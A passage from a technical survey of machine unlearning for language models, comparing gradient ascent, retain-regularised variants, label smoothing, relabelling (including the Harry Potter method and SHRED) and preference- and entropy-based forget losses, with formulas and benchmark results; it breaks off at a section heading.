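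Training stopped when the forbidden passages' average scores on two measures of extractability were at or below those for 10,000 passages the model had never seen. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token, given the true preceding text, is the true next token. For extraction likelihood, the passage is cut at many points and the model continues greedily from each. The score is the average share of ten-token runs in the model's output that also occur in the true continuation. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the thresholds were 33.3% for memorisation accuracy and 5.7% for extraction likelihood.

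| Model | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

Gradient ascent worked well on the largest model. Only about eleven updates were needed to remove 32 passages, and benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models unlearn better.

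Some individual runs did worse than the averages, though. The smallest model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 37.6% before unlearning. It rose to 45.6% after unlearning one draw of 32 passages and fell to 2.6% after unlearning another. The effect on accuracy also depended on the kind of text. Ten updates on eight passages lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.4 points when the passages were emails, and by 4.5 points when they were background sections of patents.

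Jang and colleagues report in an appendix that perplexity on general text also rose. They doubt that perplexity is a suitable measure here, because the benchmarks depend mostly on which answer the model ranks first, and that had barely changed. This defence is reasonable if the model only has to answer multiple-choice questions. But higher perplexity means higher loss, so a retain ceiling would count the damage that their main results leave out.

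The number of passages made the largest difference. Removing 128 at once from the largest model lowered its benchmark average from 52.3% to between 34.8% and 50.2%, depending on which passages were drawn. Removing the same 128 in four successive groups of 32 avoided almost all of this loss. The later groups needed only one or two passes, perhaps because the passages resembled one another.

### A stopping rule that ignores damage

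This stopping rule is a forget threshold, and it sensibly aims for the level of unfamiliar text rather than zero. Even as a test of forgetting, it shares the weaknesses of greedy decoding, because both of its measures rely on the model's top choice, and of averages, because Jang and colleagues applied it to the whole group rather than to each passage.

A more serious problem is that the rule does not refer to any other text. Training stops when the passages reach the threshold, whatever has happened to the model by then. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of rule to remove 32 code samples containing secrets, such as passwords and keys, from each of five code models. Plain ascent met the thresholds on all five, but the models kept only 55% to 89% of their original scores on a set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 61.1% of the problems at the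 first attempt before unlearning and 40.7% afterwards.

### How the model collapses

If training continues, the model becomes useless. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran ascent on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, and its utility on TOFU quickly dropped to zero, which they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality improved briefly, peaking at the sixth update on the smallest forget set, and then fell too, because a model that produces gibberish does not resemble a retrained one.

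One cause is that the loss has no upper limit and the push toward a higher loss doesn't fade. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the loss of a feedforward network grows without limit, so do the logits. Then either the last layer's weights grow without limit or, if the inputs to that layer are unbounded, its gradients can do so.

The other cause is that the weights are shared. The last layer computes the logits as z = Wh, where the vector h is the model's internal summary of the preceding text. One ascent step on the forbidden token y adds η(p − e_y)hᵀ to W, where e_y is 1 at token y and 0 elsewhere. If some unrelated text has the summary h′, its logits change by

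$$\Delta z'=\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,(p-e_y)$$

If the forbidden token is "the", ascent makes "the" less likely after every text whose summary points in a similar direction to h. Most tokens in a passage of prose are common words like this, so the model loses some ordinary grammar along with the passage. Plain ascent never trains on other text, so it never repairs this damage.

Jang and colleagues suspected that ascent spreads the model's probability more evenly over the vocabulary, and Chu and colleagues explain the drop in programming scores the same way. That may be true of mild damage, but it can't explain a full collapse. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison from earlier work in which ascent on passages from the first Harry Potter book raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to about 10⁷¹. A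 model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. A perplexity of 10⁷¹ means a loss of about 164 nats per token, which is only possible if the model is extremely confident in wrong tokens. The squeezing effect fits this result much better, and it also fits the observation by Zhang and colleagues that models tend to repeat the same words after ascent.

### How fast it diverges

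Zhang and colleagues also analyse the speed of the collapse. They compare ascent with their own negative preference loss, whose push weakens once a text is much less probable than it was in the original model. A single logit shows the difference. Under ascent, the push on an already forgotten token is about 1, so after t steps the logit has fallen by about ηt. If the push instead shrinks in proportion to the token's probability, then the distance s that the logit has fallen obeys

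$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\eta\,e^{-s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\log(1+\eta t)$$

With η = 0.1, the logit falls by 100 in 1,000 steps of ascent and by 1,000 in 10,000 steps. With the fading push, it falls by 4.6 in 1,000 steps and by 6.9 in 10,000.

Their theorem establishes the same contrast for logistic regression with two classes. With n examples to forget, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to ηt/√n under ascent, but only as √n log(1 + Cηt/n), for some constant C, under the negative preference loss. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and that there are no more of them than model weights. Passages from one novel are unlikely to be close to perpendicular, and distance from the starting weights is not the same as damage. Still, the theorem explains why ascent is useful for so few steps, and why a few extra steps do so much more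 harm under ascent than under the negative preference loss.

A push that fades can leave forbidden text easy to recover. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 other methods on three model sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the forbidden token stayed closer to being the model's top choice than it was in a retrained model, and a little further training on forget examples brought much of the text back. They attribute this partly to pushes that vanish too early. Gradient ascent keeps pushing, but in their experiments it ruined the model within tens of steps.

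### Adding a term for the retained data

The usual repair is to give the retained data a say in each update. **Gradient difference** performs ascent on a batch from the forget set and ordinary descent on a batch from the retain set, so it minimises

$$-L_F(\theta)+w\,L_R(\theta)$$

**KL-regularised ascent** replaces the retain loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' predictions on the retain set. This penalises changes to the whole next-token distribution, whereas the retain loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually follows. Maini and colleagues used both the KL and retain-loss versions as baselines for TOFU. They trained for five passes over the forget set and drew no more retain examples than forget examples in each pass, so on the smallest task at most 200 retain examples represented everything the model had to keep.

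Both repairs slow the collapse and sometimes work well. In the OPT-2.7B case above, either one kept perplexity at about 16.2. But neither limits the ascent term. If w is 10, an extra 80 nats of loss per forbidden token offsets an 8-nat rise in the retain loss, a rise large enough to reduce a decent model to guesswork. As long as the forget loss can keep rising while the retain loss stays finite, the sum has no minimum, and the resulting model depends on when training stops. Garg and colleagues found that weights still grew excessively under gradient difference. Yin and colleagues found that gradient difference destroyed the general ability of an eight-billion-parameter model.

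In experiments by Chu and colleagues, gradient ascent with a KL term preserved more programming ability than plain ascent on two of the five models and less on the other three. They suspect that their retain samples, at 128 tokens, were too short to offset forget samples of up to 512. Another possible reason is that their version also rewards divergence from the original model on the forget set, which adds a second term without a limit.

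Their own remedy was to apply ascent only to the secret and ordinary training to the code around it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then kept practically all of its programming ability. The method suits a password in a configuration file, but it is less help with a page of a novel, where every word is part of what the model should stop reciting.

### Label smoothing

Pang and colleagues try a different repair, which borrows from label smoothing, a technique that moves some of the training weight from the labelled answer to the alternatives. They pair each forbidden text with K − 1 harmless texts on similar subjects, taken from the retain set or written by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate r then sets the weights:

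$$-\Bigl(1-\tfrac{K-1}{K}\,r\Bigr)L_{\text{forbidden}}\;-\;\frac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}L_{\text{harmless},\,k}$$

At r = 0 this is plain gradient ascent. With K = 4 and r = −0.4, the forbidden text gets a weight of −1.3 and each harmless text gets +0.1, so the model learns the harmless texts while it unlearns the forbidden one. A positive r weakens the ascent on the forbidden text but also applies a little ascent to the harmless texts, which seems undesirable.

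The harmless texts pull the update away from the pure ascent direction, which can help considerably. On the Harry Potter task, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.5 at a rate of −0.4 and 19.9 at −0.8, compared with 47.3 under plain ascent and 9.0 before unlearning. Even the rate of −0.4 raised the loss by 0.25 nats per token over the original model. For OPT-2.7B, the best of the four rates in the main comparison left perplexity at about 670,000, worse than giving every token equal probability. The forbidden text's weight is negative at all these rates, so its loss can still rise without limit.

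### Why the weight needs retuning

All these repairs have a number that must be set in advance, and a good value for one job is often bad for the next. Gradient difference comes to rest where the two weighted gradients cancel, so the weight must equal the ratio of the gradients' lengths at that point. That ratio depends on the model, on how strongly it memorised the passages and on how much they resemble the retained data. It also shifts during a run, since the push on each forbidden token can grow a hundredfold as its probability falls from 0.99 towards zero. Jang and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of a passage, whereas others average it, which changes the balance by a factor of 200 for a 200-token passage.

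Pang and colleagues derive a formula for the best smoothing rate at each step, which changes during training because it depends on the current gradients. To save computation, they fix the rate at the start instead. On TOFU, when the harmless texts came from the retain set, the best rates for OPT-2.7B were −4 and −8, but no rate improved forget quality over plain ascent for Llama 2 7B. When the texts came from GPT-4o-mini, a rate of −4 did improve forget quality for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues also had to retune, even with their gentler loss. They set the retain weight to 5 for forgetting half of TOFU and to 12 for forgetting 90%.

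The outcome can depend heavily on the size of the forget set. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) applies KL-regularised ascent to Llama 3.1 8B and reports a forgetting score of 75 out of 100 when the forget set is 1% of TOFU, 0 when it is 5%, and 2 when it is 10%.

Chu and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. When they varied the weights in their selective method, programming ability changed only slightly, while the learning rate mattered a great deal. But they tried only moderate ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.5 for the KL weight, and applied ascent only to short secrets, so there was less damage for the weights to limit.

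### When plain ascent may be enough

Plain ascent is worth trying when the forget set is a few short passages and the model is reasonably large. When Jang and colleagues removed single passages from the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average was between 51.3% and 52.2% in all five runs, compared with 52.3% before removal. For a few dozen passages, removing them in small groups is probably safer than removing them all at once.

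The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case without any clear pattern, so a fixed number of updates won't do. Saving many checkpoints and testing them all afterwards is expensive, as Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out. They propose a check that runs during training. At each position, it compares the forbidden token with the model's likeliest alternatives and asks whether its share of their combined probability is at most some level ρ. If this holds for at least a fraction 1 − α of the T positions in a passage, then

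$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\ \le\ \rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$$

For 50 tokens with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the bound is 0.5⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². Because the check covers most positions, suppressing only the first token of a passage can't satisfy it. The check was designed for a loss introduced in the same paper, but it can also be used with gradient ascent.

A check on forgetting needs a check on damage beside it. With only ten or so updates in a typical run, both should follow every update and not every pass through a large dataset:

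- the generation probability of each passage separately, with attention to the highest and not the average
- the retain loss on texts that play no part in training, including some that resemble the forget set
- a few free continuations of ordinary prompts, to catch repetition early

Training should stop as soon as every passage is below its threshold. If the retain loss reaches its ceiling first, the last checkpoint under the ceiling is the best available from this run. It meets the constraint, but it is probably not the best model that does, because none of the updates took the retained data into account.

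## Relabelling: training the model to say something else

Gradient ascent drives a model away from the forbidden text without specifying what should replace it. Relabelling specifies the replacement and then trains in the usual way, by minimising a loss. For every position t, someone chooses a target distribution q_t over the next token, and training minimises

$$\sum_t\Bigl[-\sum_v q_t(v)\,\log p_\theta(v\mid \text{context}_t)\Bigr]$$

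where v runs over the vocabulary. If each q_t puts all its weight on one token, this is the ordinary loss on a substitute text. The loss has a lowest possible value, which it reaches when the model's predictions equal the targets. The push on a token's logit is q_t(v) − p_θ(v), so it fades as the model gets there.

The substitute can be a whole answer, such as a refusal, or a separate prediction for every token of the original text.

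### Refusals

A refusal is the simplest substitute for the forbidden text. Maini and colleagues paired each TOFU question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer", and minimised the loss on these pairs plus the loss on the retained data. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea as a baseline called IDK+RT. Maini and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, but found it unstable.

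The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so a high probability of refusing puts a limit on the forbidden text:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\le 1-p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)$$

A model that refuses 99.9% of the time gives the original answer a probability of at most 0.1%. But almost all of this reduction can happen at the first token, where the model learns to begin with the "I" of "I don't know". A user who supplies the answer's first word may still get the rest, as in the earlier 50-token example. Refusals also suit questions better than prose, since "I don't know" doesn't naturally continue half a sentence from a novel.

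Refusals can also spread to other questions. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that template refusals often cause a model to lose knowledge it should keep. In an example from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model trained for five passes to forget Isaac Newton refused to give birth details for both Newton and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom the retain set did not cover. It still answered correctly about Aristotle, who was covered. The training method was KL-regularised gradient ascent, which does not target refusals. Training on refusals directly seems likely to make the problem worse.

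The wording of the refusal matters in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares three kinds of refusal for forgetting 1% of the data. A flat refusal inside the reasoning scored 0.48 on average, a refusal in the answer alone scored 0.56, and reasoning that led plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.60.

### Random and invented answers

Another option is to train on random tokens, which *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists among the existing alternatives to refusal. If training draws new random tokens at every step, the loss is lowest when the model gives every token equal probability, which produces gibberish. If it draws them once and reuses them, the model can memorise the random text.

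Invented answers keep the output fluent, but they can still reveal what the model was meant to forget or corrupt what it was meant to retain. Qin and colleagues give examples from AltPO, a method that trains on alternative answers. One fictional TOFU author writes in English, and the AltPO model replied that English was her usual language. Asked which award another author had won, it replaced the Nebula Award with the Hugo Award, which still reveals that he writes science fiction. It also gave the wrong name for an author in the retain set. When the person is real, a fluent false statement about them may also be worse than the true one they wanted removed.

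### How the Harry Potter method works

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, replaced single tokens rather than whole answers. For each position in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model that had not been trained on the books would predict next. The estimate took four steps and used the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

**1. Train a reinforced model.** They trained a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them, 3.1 million tokens in all. This copy knows the books better than the original does, so tokens whose logits have risen are probably specific to the books. They lower those logits by a multiple of the rise:

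$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}),\qquad \alpha=5$$

Suppose the logit for "Ron" rises from 10 in the original model to 11 in the reinforced one, while the logit for "her" falls from 7 to 6. The generic logits are 5 for "Ron" and 7 for "her", so "her" becomes the label. This step fails when the original model already gives "Ron" a probability near 1, because further training then changes very little. It can also backfire if "Ron" and "Hermione" merely swap places in the reinforced model.

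**2. Replacing the names.** GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and suggested a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich substituted these into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. After "Jon studies", for example, the model is not especially likely to predict "magic".

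**3. Construct the labels.** They took the predictions on the translated text, subtracted the correction from the reinforced model, and kept the most probable token at each position. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", this procedure alone would teach the model to call the same person Harry and then Jon. To prevent this, once a name had appeared, they left its repeats out of the loss and lowered the logits of its replacements.

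**4. Fine-tune on the original text.** The model reads the original words as context but learns to predict the generic labels. In one passage the label for "Ron" was "her" and the label for "wands" was "gaze". The context must stay original because if the method only renamed Harry to Jon inside the model, a user could ask about Jon and swap the names back in the answer.

Unlearning took about 150 training steps and roughly one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for the original training. The method used no retain set. Most labels for ordinary words probably matched what the model already predicted, which would have preserved its general language ability.

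Eldan and Russinovich measured familiarity with the books by having GPT-4 grade completions of 300 prompts. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.4% on the harder half of the ARC science questions and from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Name replacement alone could match the familiarity score, but its benchmark results were lower. The reinforced model alone failed on prompts as simple as asking for Harry's best friends.

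They reported a few leaks themselves, such as the model still listing Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. They also warned that the books' distinctive names may have made the job easier, and that non-fiction would be harder.

### What later tests found

They released the model and invited others to test it. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) put ten informal queries to it and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter. One reply correctly explained "muggle" but credited the series to Terry Pratchett.

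*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) describes a more systematic search. Of about 1,000 chunks from the first four books, 188 had nearly the same score on a membership test after unlearning as before. The model generated 20 continuations of each of these chunks, and 5.3% of the continuations scored at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story. The model also retained the fact that a dragon guards the Gringotts vaults, but avoided the real name by attributing it to an invented "Harry Roper" series.

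Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, confirmed that the unlearned model's familiarity was much lower than the original's, by 77%, and found that it was still lower when they asked in Spanish or Russian. But the model answered trivia questions about as well as the original did. They suspect that the familiarity score makes the method look more effective than it is, because the model must use terms from the books to score highly, and the training teaches it to avoid those terms. Training the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the books brought its familiarity close to the original level. Unlearning had also made the model less familiar with related subjects such as English mythology.

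These tests mostly measure knowledge, and none measured the probability of generating passages, so they don't show how well the method stops recitation. The scores labelled "WHP" in MUSE don't show this either, because Shi and colleagues did no relabelling. They only subtracted the reinforced model's predictions while generating text. On the Harry Potter books, this version cut the verbatim score from 99.8 to 18.0 but the knowledge score only from 59.4 to 55.7.

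### One token worked through

Eldan and Russinovich needed GPT-4 and a second trained model to find their substitutes. Training the model on its own predictions, with the memorised token removed, takes less compute and is a form of self-distillation.

Suppose the model gives the memorised word a probability of 0.90 and two other words 0.06 and 0.04. Removing the memorised word leaves 0.10, and dividing by that gives a target of 0.60 and 0.40. An instruction only to lower 0.90 would accept this outcome and many others:

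| | Memorised word | First alternative | Second alternative | Some unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Fixed target | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Only lowered, example 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only lowered, example 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the gibberish and made-up content that unlearned models produce to this lack of control over the other tokens, in *Distinguishable Deletion*. Gradient ascent tends towards the first example because of the squeezing effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, this effect grows stronger as the suppressed token becomes less likely, so the distortion is greatest once forgetting is nearly complete.

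Relabelling also pushes hardest on the memorised word at the start. The push falls from 0.90 to zero, whereas under ascent it grows from 0.10 towards 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model splits neatly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log(1-p_y)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{others}})$$

Here p_y is the probability of the memorised word and p_others is the model's distribution over all other words, rescaled to add up to 1. Minimising the first part lowers the memorised word's probability, and minimising the second keeps the other words in their original proportions. At the start, the first part is 2.30 nats and the second is zero. The formula also gives an upper bound on the memorised word's probability from the measured loss. If the divergence at a position is at most 0.1, the memorised word's probability there is at most 9.5%.

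Even a good target in this sense can leave the model reciting the passage in slightly different words, for example with "big" in place of "large". *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that suppressing only the exact token moves probability to close rephrasings, and proposes suppressing the model's other confident predictions as well. Yang and colleagues object that someone then has to choose which tokens to suppress, and a bad choice harms both forgetting and retention.

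### Lowering the logit everywhere

Dong and colleagues lower the memorised token's target probability rather than removing the token entirely. At every position in the forget text, they subtract a fixed amount γ from the token's logit and train the model to match the resulting distribution. With γ = 3, the target for the word with probability 0.90 is 0.31, but the target for a token at 0.999 is still 0.98. A small γ therefore has the least effect on the most strongly memorised text.

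Their results on a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters show the benefit of a fixed end point. Raising γ from 10 to 30 had little effect because the target probability for the memorised token was already close to zero. Extraction likelihood, which was 0.202 before unlearning, fell from 0.019 to 0.013, and average benchmark accuracy fell from 49.9% to 49.8%. With gradient ascent at the strongest setting tested, accuracy was 40.4% and the output was almost entirely repetition. Self-distillation also made the model's writing less like human text, with a score for this resemblance falling from 0.72 to 0.44 at γ = 30.

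### SHRED: lowering it only where it matters

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) changes the targets at only some positions. The original model first computes the probability of every token in each forget text, and SHRED selects the least probable half for forgetting. The idea is that names, dates and unusual events are harder to predict than grammar and stock phrases, even in a text the model has memorised. SHRED skips the opening tokens, which are improbable only because the model has little context for them.

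At the marked positions, the target is built as in the example, by removing the memorised token and rescaling the remaining probabilities. At all other positions, the target is the original prediction, so the unmarked half of the forget text serves as a retain set. A stronger version, for paraphrases, also removes the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the distribution. The two versions give the same target where the memorised token has at least 90% of the probability by itself.

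The published loss mistakenly compares the model with the target only over tokens that remain in the target, which leaves out the memorised one. In the example, the model's rescaled probabilities for the other two words already match the target's 0.60 and 0.40, so the loss would be zero before training began. Since training did make the model forget, the code presumably includes the memorised token in the comparison.

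Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on MUSE, RWKU and Hubble. RWKU contains questions about 200 famous people. Hubble uses eight-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, so its forget set was part of the original training rather than later fine-tuning.

| Test | Forget score, before → after | Retrained | Utility, before → after | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE News (verbatim) | 0.584 → 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.552 → 0.389 | 0.550 |
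| MUSE Books (knowledge) | 0.594 → 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.669 → 0.519 | 0.745 |
| RWKU | 80.1 → 27.7 | none | 63.5 → 56.5 | none |
| Hubble, facts (verbatim) | 1.000 → 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.501 → 0.512 | 0.515 |
| Hubble, literature (verbatim) | 0.197 → 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.501 → 0.505 | 0.515 |

The method forgets very well, and on three of the four tests that include a retrained model for comparison, its score is very close to that model's. Utility held up on Hubble, where the measure is a general knowledge exam. But on MUSE, where the questions concern the retain set, the model lost 30% of its score on News and 22% on Books. The unmarked tokens in the forget text can help preserve grammar and common phrases, but they contain no information about other news stories.

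A summary score can hide this kind of loss. In TOFU, model utility rose from 0.63 to 0.66, mainly because very low scores on real authors and world facts improved, even though the probability of correct answers on the retain set fell from 0.99 to 0.74. If that probability is length-normalised, as is usual in TOFU, the retain loss rose by about 0.3 nats per token, three times a tolerance of 0.1.

The SHRED model also still invents answers. When asked for the birth date of a fictional author born on 9 June 1951, it answered 25 March 1951, and the retrained model answered 12 August 1971. Hu and colleagues count both as successful forgetting. The SHRED model got the year right, though one answer proves little.

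Other results favour the method. Utility varied by only about 0.02 over tens of thousands of extra training steps, so training need not stop at exactly the right moment. After brief training on 40 of the forgotten TOFU examples, the forget score rose by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model and 0.47 for negative preference optimisation. Marking every position, which is roughly what Dong and colleagues do, gave a worse trade-off than marking 50% to 75% of them.

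### Relabelling under a retain ceiling

Unlike gradient ascent, relabelling uses a loss that has a minimum, so training can settle there. But it doesn't limit damage to the model's performance on other texts, because they depend on the same weights and the relabelling loss doesn't measure the effect on them. Maini and colleagues added the retain loss with a fixed weight, which penalises this damage but doesn't cap it.

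A retain ceiling supplies the missing limit, and the relabelling loss can serve as the forget term:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L_R(\theta)\le c$$

The sum runs over the N positions with a target. The forget term can't fall below zero, so training can't keep lowering it indefinitely by making an improbable passage even less probable. If the model can't match the targets within the ceiling, the ceiling limits how far relabelling goes. On MUSE News, for instance, a tight ceiling might have stopped SHRED before it lost so much of the retained knowledge, though it would probably have forgotten less of the target text too. Using a ceiling requires collecting a retain set, which SHRED was designed to avoid.

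The ceiling does not improve the substitute answers. A model can satisfy it and still refuse too often on subjects missing from the retain set, or confidently state a false birthday.

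## Choosing what to push down on the forbidden text

Each training step moves the weights against ∇G + λ∇L_R, where G is the forget term and L_R is the retain loss. To keep the retain loss under its ceiling, the multiplier λ must be large enough for the retain gradient to cancel the forget gradient. A moderate λ soon suffices if the forget gradient shrinks as the text becomes improbable. If the forget gradient stays large, the retain loss exceeds the ceiling whenever λ grows too slowly, and a model that has collapsed by then may not recover.

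### Probability and its logarithm

The opening formula minimises the generation probability p, while gradient ascent minimises log p. For a single passage, both have the same best model under a given ceiling, because log p always rises with p. But their gradients differ by a factor of p:

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$$

The gradient of p, the probability of the forbidden text, is p times the gradient of log p. Once p has fallen to one in a million, its gradient is a millionth of the gradient of log p, and even a small multiplier can hold the retain loss down. The gradient of log p has no factor of p to shrink it, which is why gradient ascent collapses.

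The same factor is also a problem at the start of unlearning when the text is long. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.005 and a 200-token passage has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The longer passage's gradient is then negligible compared with the retain gradient, even though the model still recites stretches of the passage. Adam, the usual optimiser, can't restore the balance because it rescales the sum of the two gradients.

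Cutting the text into 50-token pieces helps. One can also minimise a power of p:

$$\nabla p^{\beta}=\beta\,p^{\beta}\,\nabla\log p$$

With β = 1/n for a text of n tokens, p^β is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 here whatever the length. A small exponent like this gives long texts a usable gradient, but training also keeps pushing their probability down long after they are forgotten. When the token probabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability of the 200-token passage drops below 10⁻⁶⁰, but p^β only drops to 0.5.

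### Preference losses

Negative preference optimisation, the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed, treats the forbidden text as a rejected answer with no preferred answer beside it:

$$G=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\Bigl(1+\bigl(p/p_0\bigr)^{\beta}\Bigr),\qquad \nabla G=W\,\nabla\log p,\qquad W=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

Here p₀ is the passage's probability under the original model. At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the loss acts like gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, W is 0.67 once the probability has fallen by a factor of a thousand and 0.18 once it has fallen by a factor of ten billion. As β approaches zero, W stays at 1 and the loss becomes gradient ascent. The loss can't go below zero and reaches it only in the limit p = 0, so it doesn't define a point at which forgetting is complete.

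Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to measuring progress from the original model. Suppose two passages now have a probability of 10⁻⁶, one down from 0.61 and the other from 10⁻⁴. With β = 0.1, W is 0.42 for the passage that the model used to recite and 0.77 for the one it hardly knew. They also found that W was close to 1 for most examples during the first pass over the data, and that the model lost more utility in the early passes than under their own alternative, SimNPO. It drops the original model and normalises for length:

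$$G=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+p^{\beta/n}\bigr),\qquad \nabla G=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2p^{\beta/n}}{1+p^{\beta/n}}\,\nabla\log p$$

On the 5% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for the original preference loss, at about the same model utility.

SimNPO's push lasts longer, though. With β = 1, a 50-token passage whose token probabilities have fallen from 0.99 to 0.5 still gets two thirds of its initial push, although the probability of the whole passage is already 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Under the original loss with β = 0.1, the push would be down to 6%. Fan and colleagues combined each loss with a retain loss at a fixed weight. The probability of correct answers on the retain set fell from 0.99 to 0.56 with SimNPO and to 0.51 with the original loss. Even a probability of 0.56 means an average loss of at least 0.58 nats per token, so neither model would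 have met a tolerance of 0.1.

### Entropy, logit margins and clamps

Entropy terms push the whole prediction towards uncertainty, not only the forbidden token's probability towards zero. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

The entropy H of the model's next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens are equally likely, so minimising −H leads to a uniform distribution. When the model is almost certain of a token, small changes to that token's logit barely change the entropy, so the gradient is weak.

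Entesari and colleagues discuss a variant that minimises the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the model's prediction. Its push on token v is p_v − 1/V, which is strong at the start but fades near uniformity. They count the fading as a defect, since it slows training, and propose logit-margin flattening instead:

$$G=\delta^2,\qquad \delta=\max_k z_k-\frac1V\sum_k z_k$$

averaged over the tokens of the text. The push on the largest logit is about 2δ. Near uniformity, the cross-entropy variant pushes with only about δ/V, so for a vocabulary of 32,000 flattening is some 64,000 times stronger. The margin also limits the largest probability of any token:

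$$\max_k p_k\le\Bigl(1+(V-1)\,e^{-\frac{V}{V-1}\delta}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a margin of 10 caps every token's probability at 41%, and a margin of 5 caps it at 0.46%. A margin of 12.3 at every position is enough to keep a 50-token passage below the 0.1% extraction cut-off. Flattening keeps reducing the margin beyond this point, towards zero.

**Clamped entropy** does stop. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, minimise

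$$G=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \tau\log V-H_t\bigr)$$

where H_t is the entropy at position t of an N-token text. Once a token's entropy reaches the fraction τ of the maximum, its gradient is exactly zero. If every forget token is past that point, only the retain loss still moves the weights. With their setting of τ = 0.7 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the threshold is 7.26 nats, the same uncertainty as a choice among about 1,400 equally likely tokens. The memorised token can keep a probability of at most 36%.

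The table shows how much these terms differ for a single memorised token. It gives each term's push on that token's logit when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 31,999 tokens.

| Forget term | Push at p = 0.99 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Preference loss, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
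| Negative entropy | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| Clamped entropy, τ = 0.7 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Logit margin | 29.9 | 20.7 | 11.6 |

Flattening starts about 3,000 times as strong as log-probability. It weakens as the token is forgotten, but at p = 0.01 it is still more than ten times as strong as any other term in the table. A multiplier that can balance another term is therefore likely to be far too small to balance flattening.

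### Swapping the forget term inside one algorithm

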